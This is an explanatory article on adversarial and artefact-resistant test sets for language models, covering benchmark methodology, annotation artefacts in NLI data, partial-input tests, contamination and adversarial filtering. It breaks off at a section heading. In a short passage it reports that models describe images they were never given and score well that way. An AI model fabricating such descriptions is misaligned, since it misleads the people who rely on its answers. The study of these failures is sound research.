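# Adversarial and artefact-resistant test sets: how they are built, what they show about language models, and what they cost

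## Benchmarks, language inference and how test scores mislead

Adversarial and artefact-resistant test sets are collections of questions that researchers build so that a machine-learning model cannot score well on them by a trick. A model that learns from examples picks up whatever patterns predict the right answer, including accidental ones. If an ordinary test contains the same accidental patterns, the score will overstate what the model has learned. A pattern that comes from the way people made the dataset, and not from the task, is called an artefact, and a way of answering that exploits it is called a shortcut. Much of the research on this problem concerns language inference, the task of deciding what follows from a piece of text.

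### Benchmarks and the random split

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts: a learning problem that fixes what the model must predict, a standard dataset with a training set and an evaluation set, a metric that turns answers into a score, and a public leaderboard. The arrangement goes back to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA wanted a way to tell whether the AI research it paid for was getting anywhere. Developers may do as they like with the training set. They then run the finished model on the evaluation set, or test set, and average its errors:

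test error = (1/n) × Σ loss(model's answer to item i, correct answer to item i)

This average is useful because it estimates the expected error, which is the error the model would make over an endless supply of further items from the same source. For the estimate to hold, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the test items be independent of the model (so nobody trained it on them), that they be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that there be enough of them. All three conditions can hold even when the model has learned the wrong thing, because further items from the same source can contain the same accidental patterns.

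Developers usually make training and test sets by randomly splitting one pool of data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can mislead, using a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A model could sort them by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A random split gives both sets the same arrangement, and adding more pictures from the same source would not change that. All three rules therefore get a high test score, and the score doesn't show which one the model learned. A standard neural network learned position, and did no better than chance when the shapes were moved.

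The same thing happens with real data. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to diagnose pneumonia from the file properties of children's chest X-rays, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings, without the images themselves. When they trained and tested it on different parts of the training pool, its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on sick and on healthy children, where chance is 0.5) was 0.992. On the dataset's official test images, it was 0.496. Some published studies pool all the images and split them again, which risks carrying the file shortcut into the new test set.

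### Language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies their relation as entailment if the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction if it contradicts it, or neutral if it leaves it open. Entailment here is looser than logical proof, requiring only that a reader who accepts the premise and applies ordinary knowledge of the world should accept the hypothesis.

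For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, recruited about 2,500 online workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions to order. The instructions gave this example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

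- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The finished corpus has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs for adjusting a model and 10,000 test pairs. Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption in only one of these sets. Test premises therefore never appear in training, but the same pool of crowd workers wrote the training and test hypotheses under the same instructions. MultiNLI, a broader successor, takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English, but its hypotheses were collected in much the same way, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024).

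Predicate entailment is a narrower task within NLI in which the participants stay fixed and only the relation between them changes. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) gives the example that "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA" but does not entail "John drove to IKEA". The entailment from "shopped in" to "went to" is directional, because John may have gone to IKEA to meet a friend. Paraphrases such as "arrived at" and "got to" entail each other.

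The direction of entailment matters for question answering. If a system finds a news report that John went to IKEA and someone asks whether he shopped there, it will answer yes if it detects only that the two predicates are related, although the report doesn't establish that he did. Similarity is symmetric, so a model can become very good at spotting related phrases without being able to tell which one follows from the other, and SNLI and MultiNLI seldom test that ability.

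### How writing to order leaves artefacts

Workers paid to write three sentences per caption soon find shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. A quick way to write a neutral sentence is to add a purpose or cause that the premise neither states nor rules out. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. In the neutral hypothesis, she does this "to help provide for her family", and in the contradiction, she is "not taking money" for the sticks. For entailments, workers used vaguer wording, changing a dog to an animal, a guitar to an instrument, and an exact number to "some" or "at least".

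To find such words the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information of each word with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is above zero when a word appears with a label more often than it would if the two were unrelated. The instructions explain some of the results. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the top entailment words in SNLI, and both appear in the worked example about the dogs. The neutral sentence in that example has a purpose clause. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs. Length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. In addition, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words already in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

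No single word determines the label of many items, but together the clues let a simple classifier label about two thirds of SNLI correctly without seeing the premise. None of these items is wrong in itself, since "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about children in a park. The fault is in the distribution of items, because negation and contradiction occur together far more often in SNLI than in the language at large.

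Some habits belong to individual writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, compared a random split with a split by writer, in which the people who wrote the test items had written none of the training items. On OpenBookQA, a science question set in which one worker wrote 24% of the questions, the accuracy of the language model BERT dropped by 12 to 23 points in all five trials with groups of less productive writers. To check whether some writers simply set harder questions, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved a small share of each one's items into the training set. Accuracy on the rest quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which difficulty alone would not explain. On MultiNLI, with 380 writers and far more items, the effect was small and mixed. Geva and colleagues recommend using separate writers for the test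 set. That deals with personal quirks but not with habits shared by most of the crowd, which probably include negating the premise.

### Three problems under the name of overfitting

People use "overfitted to the benchmark" to mean different things. One meaning is that the model has learned artefacts that the training and test data share, as the sections above describe. This can happen without the model having access to the test set and without anyone doing anything improper.

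Scores can also mislead when developers tune to the test set through repeated use. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem with a task whose inputs are random noise and whose labels are fair coin flips, so any honest method has an expected score of 50%. A developer can still score above 50% by checking many variants against the public score and keeping the best, which fits the method to the particular flips in that test set. The gain disappears on a fresh set of flips. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a way to consult held-out data adaptively without this loss of validity. The older proposal was to make analysts fix their whole procedure in advance, which Google's post on the reusable holdout calls too restrictive for complex data analysis.

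Evidence from competitions suggests that reusing a test set does less harm than one would expect. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public leaderboard scores with final scores on a separate, single-use test set in over a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle, and finds little sign of substantial overfitting. Popular benchmarks stay in use longer than contests, however, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that years of selecting methods that do well on a benchmark can have the same effect as tuning.

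The remaining problem is contamination, where test items have entered the training data. It has become pressing because language models first learn from vast amounts of web text (pretraining), and benchmarks are on the web. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have had pretraining but little or no further training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing past the answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model produced its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error; DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped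 from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway, and it also misses any items that a model has seen but does not recite.

Reworded copies of test items are harder to catch. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. No single standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs they found. They also trained the model on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not change, though the model was near chance on it to begin with. Recalling particular answers cannot explain the gain on unseen items. The model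 seems more likely to have learned patterns that the items share, so in practice the boundary between contamination and artefact learning is blurred.

The remedies still differ a good deal in what they reach:

| Remedy | Shared artefacts | Tuning by repeated use | Test items in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete test items from the training data | No effect | No effect | Helps, but misses most rewordings |
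| Keep the test set on a private server | No effect | Slows it; each submission still returns a score | Helps |
| Keep adding new items by the old procedure | No effect | Helps | Helps until the new items spread |
| Reusable holdout, or a final test set for one use only | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Separate writers for the test set | Removes personal habits only | No effect | No effect |
| Make the test set by a different process | Helps | Helps only while the set is new | Helps only if the text is new to the model |

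The first column shows why adversarial and artefact-resistant test sets exist. Most of the effort against inflated scores goes into keeping test sets secret and fresh, but if the same crowd wrote new, secret hypotheses under the same instructions, they would still be full of "nobody" and "never". As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) puts it, "Even with pristine data, models exploit spurious patterns." *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, also lists artefacts and contamination as separate problems with separate remedies.

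### Precision and recall

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor measure when a model returns a degree of confidence and the user decides how much confidence counts as a "yes". Work on predicate entailment therefore uses precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of true entailments that it answers "yes" to.

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of predicates, 40 of them true entailments. With a strict threshold, a model might accept 20 pairs, 18 of them correctly, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. With a lax threshold, it might accept 60 pairs, 36 of them correctly, which lowers precision to 60% and raises recall to 90%. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. A model that ignores direction will accept both the valid inference "shopped in, therefore went to" and its invalid converse,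 which lowers its precision.

Guessing yields a precision equal to the share of true entailments, 40% in the example, so raw areas under the curve are not comparable between datasets with different shares. Normalised AUC corrects for this with the formula (A − ξ) / (1 − ξ), where ξ is the precision of guessing and A is the area under the part of the curve where precision exceeds ξ. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, which papers often print as 100.

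### Hard, artefact-free and extrinsic

Descriptions of new test sets often conflate three properties. A set is hard if current models do badly on it. It is artefact-free if a model can predict the labels only by doing the task. It is extrinsic if its makers used a different process from the one that produced the training data, so that artefacts learned in training should not help.

Hard sets can be full of artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one deletes the items a classifier gets right without seeing the premise, contradictions containing "no" disappear. The word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it still helps predict the label. A set can also be easy without offering such shortcuts. For example, if stars and moons are randomised in position and size, neither property gives away the label, but any model that looks at shape will find the set easy.

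Extrinsic sets such as BoOQA, a test of directional entailment drawn from news text, can also have artefacts. A model that saw only the hypotheses reached a normalised AUC of 51.0 on the English version after training on BoOQA's own items, so the hypotheses contain clues to the answers. The same kind of model scored at most 2.8 after training on LevyHolt, the usual training set for the task, which suggests that models do not learn those clues from LevyHolt.

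A test set is therefore extrinsic only in relation to particular training data. BoOQA would stop being extrinsic for any model trained on it, and its makers advise anyone who tests a new method on it to repeat the hypothesis-only check. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes that evaluators do not know what text large language models have already seen, so the check is incomplete for these models.

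## Detecting shortcuts by hiding part of the question

The most direct way to detect shortcuts in a dataset is to hide information the task requires and measure how well a model still does. In natural language inference (NLI), for example, nobody should be able to tell whether a premise supports a hypothesis without reading the premise. If a model that sees only the hypothesis gets the label right far more often than it would by guessing, the hypothesis must contain clues to the label. Researchers call this a partial-input test, and they call the NLI model a hypothesis-only model. In choices-only tests, a model sees the answer options of a multiple-choice question but not the question. In blind tests, it answers questions about a picture or video without seeing it.

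Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training item and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut-down training items.
4. Test it on the cut-down test items.

Researchers usually compare the score on incomplete items with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so its baseline is 34%, and a hypothesis-only score of 60% would be a strong sign of shortcuts. In a dataset where 85% of the items share one label, a score of 85% would be no evidence of them. With large language models, researchers often skip the training and prompt an existing model with the incomplete item. This takes less compute but can miss many shortcuts.

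### Hypothesis-only models

Two groups ran this test on NLI data in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used a classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs a hypothesis contains, and it labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% for the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% for new kinds, against a baseline of about 35% for both. The clues were almost as useful on new kinds of text, presumably because the workers had written all the hypotheses in the same way.

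Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the baseline on six of them:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to order | 69.0 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Semantic Proto-Roles | Converted from another language task | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21.1 |
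| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote them to order | 55.5 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| SciTail | Made from science questions, labelled by workers | 66.6 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| JOCI | Generated by software, labelled by workers | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5.4 |
| FrameNet Plus | Converted from another language task | 61.1 | 57.5 | 3.6 |
| Add-one RTE | Edited sentences, labelled by workers | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SICK | Edited sentences, labelled by workers | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
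| Definite Pronoun Resolution | Converted from another language task | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| MPE | Simplified captions, labelled by workers | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |

Relative to the baseline, the gains were largest on the two datasets whose hypotheses were written by people specifically for the dataset. Other ways of producing hypotheses leave clues too. On Semantic Proto-Roles, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result, 80.6%, for models that saw the whole item. To make negative items for FrameNet Plus, software replaced one word of a sentence with a word that was not a paraphrase of it. "That is the way the system works" could become "That is the way the system creations", and a model can detect the broken grammar without the premise.

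Dataset makers now often use language models in place of crowd workers, which makes the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and a third of the training premises. They then trained BERT classifiers to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. These classifiers labelled 96% of GPT-4's test hypotheses correctly, 91% of Llama's and 86% of Mistral's, compared with 72% of the human ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. Its labels were at least as good as the crowd's. In a sample of 300 items, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's.

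The classifier trained on the human hypotheses also did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on human ones (72%). The GPT-4 set would therefore make a poor extrinsic test for a model trained on SNLI, even though a different process produced it. GPT-4 followed the same instructions as the crowd workers and used similar wording, such as "person" and "outdoors" in entailments. The three models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their phrasing more.

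### Separating learned patterns from prior knowledge

A hypothesis-only model may score well because it has learned accidental patterns in the dataset or because it has learned facts about the world. One SciTail hypothesis is that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a model that has learned some biology can guess that a science text will support it. Poliak and colleagues were more willing to accept such background knowledge than accidental patterns, but their test could not distinguish the two. The distinction matters more now because large language models have learned far more about the world than a small network trained on one dataset.

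The Test-set Stress-Test, which Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, built for benchmarks about images and videos, tries to make it. A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without looking, from what it knows about appliances. It can also answer over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from videos of indoor scenes, by always saying "2". The second trick works only for a model that has learned how this benchmark's answers are distributed. The procedure is as follows:

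1. Split the test set at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Take a language model that cannot see images (Qwen2-7B) and fine-tune it on the questions, answer options and correct answers of four folds.
3. Score it on the remaining fold. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that it gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, the score depends on how close its answer comes.
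4. Do the same with each of the other folds held out, starting each time from the original model. Every question x then has a bias score s(x) from a model that never trained on it.
5. Score the original model, without the fine-tuning, on the same questions. This is the zero-shot score.
6. Subtract: gain = average s(x) − average zero-shot score.

General knowledge that Qwen2-7B already has, such as how tall refrigerators are, raises both scores and so cancels out in the subtraction. Only the first score rises if the model learns from four folds that the answer to a counting question is usually "2". Designers can also use the bias scores to decide which questions to rewrite or remove.

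| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2-7B, trained on the other folds | Gain | GPT-4o without images, multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding.)

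Blind models can answer questions in VSI-Bench and MMMU for different reasons. Most VSI-Bench questions were generated from templates, and a blind model can learn a lot from the resulting regularities. MMMU's questions are knowledge-heavy and don't follow templates. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, yet training on the text of other MMMU questions did not improve Qwen2-7B's score. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from what models learned in pretraining. Rebalancing the answers would help VSI-Bench but would do little for MMMU, which would need questions whose answers depend on the picture.

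An ordinary blind test would have missed the problem with VSI-Bench. Before any training on benchmark questions, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, which had already been filtered to remove questions that blind models could answer. Both scores are close to chance. Training on the other folds raised the model's score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

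Models can also learn these patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other scenes, and fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding was therefore possible without the video.

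The size of a gain should be interpreted with caution. Counting only the model's top answer, instead of the probability of the correct option, changes the MMMU result from −0.7 to +5.4, about the same as on MMStar. The CV-Bench gain varied between about 13 and 18 points when Brown and colleagues reran the test or changed the folds. GPT-4o is also much stronger than Qwen2-7B, so its blind answers may rely on patterns that the smaller model could not learn. Finally, the subtraction removes everything the model already knew, including facts about the world, memorised test items and general habits of exam writers, such as making the correct option the longest. A small gain therefore means that the probe learned little from this particular test set, but the blind score may still depend on memorised items or exam writers' habits.

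### Choices-only scores on current benchmarks

In text benchmarks, the answer options can give away the answer, just as a hypothesis can. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They used each benchmark's training set where one existed, and otherwise trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half.

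| Benchmark | Content | Chance (%) | Choices-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a text | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | A cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag | 25 | 93 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Questions about common misconceptions | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with ten options | 10 | 41 |
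| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 subjects | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | A harder version of MMMU with ten options | 10 | 51 |

Some clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy, and nine of its ten options end in "J/K", while the correct one is just "0". Another asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria, and the correct option is much longer than the rest.

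Adding wrong options makes guessing harder but can make the correct option stand out more. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to go from four options to ten, which cut the chance level from 25% to 10%, but choices-only accuracy rose slightly. Chandak and colleagues also found a choices-only accuracy of 61% on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options were all written by a language model. Together with the GPT-4 hypotheses, this suggests that a model can easily tell another model's text from human text, or at least that such text follows very regular patterns.

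The MMMU-Pro score of 51% seems inconsistent with the Stress-Test's finding that MMMU's text has few learnable patterns. But MMMU-Pro changed MMMU by removing the questions that text-only models could answer and adding answer options, and the new options may have introduced patterns that MMMU didn't have. The studies also used different probes. In addition, Chandak and colleagues pooled two versions of MMMU-Pro, which would inflate the score if the same options appeared in both the training and test halves.

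These probes were trained on similar items, and prompting a model without such training detects much less. Given only the options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted and 41% after training. Relying on prompting can therefore be misleading. GoldenSwag was made partly to lower HellaSwag's choices-only score, and its score is lower when researchers prompt a model, but it is higher when they train one.

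*MIRAGE* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models readily describe images they were never given, and score surprisingly well on image benchmarks while doing so. One model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without seeing any X-rays. Models' scores fell markedly when the prompt told them that there was no image and that they should guess. A blind test that asks for a guess may therefore understate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

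Recent measurements suggest that models can keep much of their score on popular benchmarks without seeing the material the questions are about. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, removed the reading passages from two benchmarks and the images or videos from two others. Models lost 56% of their accuracy on QuALITY, 43% on RACE, 35% on MMMU-Pro and 34% on Video-MME. Average accuracy on RACE was about 91% with the passages and so roughly 52% without them, which is twice the chance level. Accuracy fell most on QuALITY, but Eltahir and colleagues had first removed the questions that models could answer without the passage.

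A test can be built so that models score close to chance when they see only the answer options. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models on combined text, image and sound, reports a score of 29.96% from the options alone, where chance is 25%. When models had all the text but no images or sound, they scored 16 points above chance on average, compared with 45 to 55 points when they had all three.

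The chance baseline can be hard to determine when an audit compares blind and ordinary runs. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines how often blind answers do as well as a full run on MMStar. Even blind answers unrelated to the questions would sometimes tie with the full run, and the audit puts that baseline at 17.0%. Without it, a reader would mistake coincidence for a defect in the benchmark.

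### What a high score proves

A model can score 67% or more on SNLI while ignoring the premise, but this does not show that trained models do ignore it. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they took the gap as evidence that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a model that always gave the same answers as the classifier would have scored zero on the hard items, so the full model must have been using something else as well.

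Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model got right, and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks the ox through a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that relies only on the hypothesis will give the old answer, because the hypothesis hasn't changed.

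They made 600 such items, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A RoBERTa model trained on the ordinary SNLI data, including its artefacts, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for neutral to entailment. So the model usually used the premise, though the paper's title overstates this. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test with more tasks, datasets and kinds of model, and found that some models do rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

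There is similar evidence for multiple choice. Eltahir and colleagues combined the options of five questions about the same passage into one list of 20, so that a model could no longer get a question right by rejecting three bad options. The longer list should make little difference to a model that recognises the correct answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. Stronger models seem to depend less on elimination, at least on this benchmark.

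Another objection to partial-input scores is that a model that sees only the options might work out what the question was and then answer it. Suppose the options are a Styrofoam plate, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also reason that the other three are hard to recycle, so the question is probably about recycling and the soda can is correct. Only the first approach is a shallow trick, since the second uses knowledge that the question was meant to test.

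*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models on multiple-choice benchmarks with the questions hidden. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason step by step improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when the models saw the question. The researchers then read 180 of the reasoning traces. In some, the model used a superficial cue, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often it recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question and chose the correct option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched 9% of the time on ARC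 and 13% on MMLU.

I find it plausible that strong models often succeed this way, but the evidence is incomplete. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, although these traces passed some standard checks. The benchmarks are also public, so a model may have remembered the question instead of inferring it. No guess reproduced the original wording exactly, which makes simple recitation less likely, but a model could still have remembered the question vaguely.

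Audits that try to make this distinction face the same difficulty. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) has three models answer from the options alone and guess the question. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if the models answer correctly and the guessed question does not match the real one. This reduces the share of suspect items in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%, while HellaSwag still has 31%. However, a model that had memorised an item could supply the real question, so the check would not count that item as having a shortcut. *BenchMarker*'s separate search for leaked items found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so 6% may well be too low.

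Medical benchmarks show how hard it is to separate memory from inference. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked current models to reconstruct hidden medical questions from their answer options. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%. Better models reconstructed more questions, which either better memory or better guessing could explain. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Still, the questions that a model both reconstructed and answered correctly never exceeded 25.2% of the total, so neither explanation can account for most of the score.

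How much it matters that a model can answer with part of the question hidden depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If ARC is meant to measure knowledge of science, a model that infers the missing question and answers it has shown that knowledge. VSI-Bench is meant to measure understanding of a video's content, so Brown and colleagues count anything that makes the visual input unnecessary as a shortcut, whether it is knowledge, inference or an uneven distribution of correct answers. NLI is closer to VSI-Bench, because the task is to judge the relation between two texts.

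A high partial-input score therefore shows that a model can answer many items without the hidden part, so answering those items correctly is weak evidence that a model used that part. It doesn't show that the clues are accidental, or that a model given the whole item ignores any of it. Srikanth and Rudinger call such scores "agnostic warning signs".

### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

A partial-input test can find only the patterns that are visible in the part it keeps. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by planting code words in SNLI. They add one of three words (A, C or E) to each premise and one of three others (B, D or F) to each hypothesis, so that the two together reveal the label:

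| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so it doesn't predict the label on its own. If the items consist only of these code words, a model that sees only the hypothesis or only the premise can do no better than chance. A model that sees both can memorise the nine combinations and score 100% without understanding any English.

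SNLI contains natural patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only version of BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. One of these has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the extra word was "camera". No person would call that a contradiction. But in SNLI, children mentioned with a camera are often smiling at it, and several similar training items were labelled contradiction. An ordinary NLI model can use this pattern, which a hypothesis-only model can't detect.

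The score also depends on which model is tested on the partial question. When Chandak and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, it learned nothing from the options of MMLU-Pro and stayed at the baseline. A researcher using only DeBERTa might have concluded that the options contained no shortcuts, although Qwen3-4B scores 41% on them. The zero on Definite Pronoun Resolution in the 2018 experiments may be a similar case. Its hypotheses repeat the whole premise with the pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". The network that Poliak and colleagues used could not reject that sentence without the premise, but a model with enough common sense could.

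Blind tests also cannot find shortcuts in the images they hide. When a classifier diagnosed pneumonia from the file properties of chest X-rays, its shortcut was entirely in the image files. Someone who removed the images and found that accuracy fell to chance would have wrongly concluded that a good score on that dataset required looking at the lungs.

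## Filtering out the items that shortcuts solve

Before releasing a test, a dataset maker can remove the items that a model can answer by a shortcut. Adversarial filtering automates this. A chosen model, called the adversary model, attempts every item, and the maker removes or replaces the items it answers easily. If a language model wrote the wrong answers of a multiple-choice test, the maker can keep each question and replace its least convincing wrong answers with more convincing ones. Items written by people usually have no spare answers to swap in, so the maker deletes the easy items entirely.

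### Replacing weak wrong answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering for a test of common sense about everyday events. Each item gives a video caption and the first words of the next one, and the model chooses between four endings. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong endings is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

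The right ending normally comes from the real caption. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 candidates per item, and the researchers chose among them as follows:

1. Start with nine candidates for each item.
2. Train the adversary model on a random 80% of the items to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other 20%, find candidates that the adversary correctly rates below the real ending. Replace two of them per item with unused candidates that it finds more plausible.
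4. Draw a new random split and repeat until the adversary's accuracy stops falling.

The adversary combined four small classifiers that used features of style, such as sentence length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings and removed gibberish. People answered 88% of the finished items correctly, while the best language inference models of the time scored below 60%.

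BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words in those endings were also shuffled. Chance is 25%. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. Filtering with a stronger model was not enough to fix this. When the researchers used BERT to filter endings written by the older language model behind SWAG, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, because that model's writing was too different from human writing. With endings from GPT, a newer model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

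The new dataset, HellaSwag, therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT as the adversary. It also added passages from how-to articles. Longer endings were easier for BERT because they gave GPT more chances to make a detectable mistake. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two-sentence endings and 50% on three-sentence endings. The researchers chose two sentences, which people could still judge easily. Crowd workers identified generated endings that sounded realistic, so that the researchers could replace those endings. On the final 70,000 items, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. The other models did worse than BERT, although the filter had not targeted them.

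### Deleting predictable items

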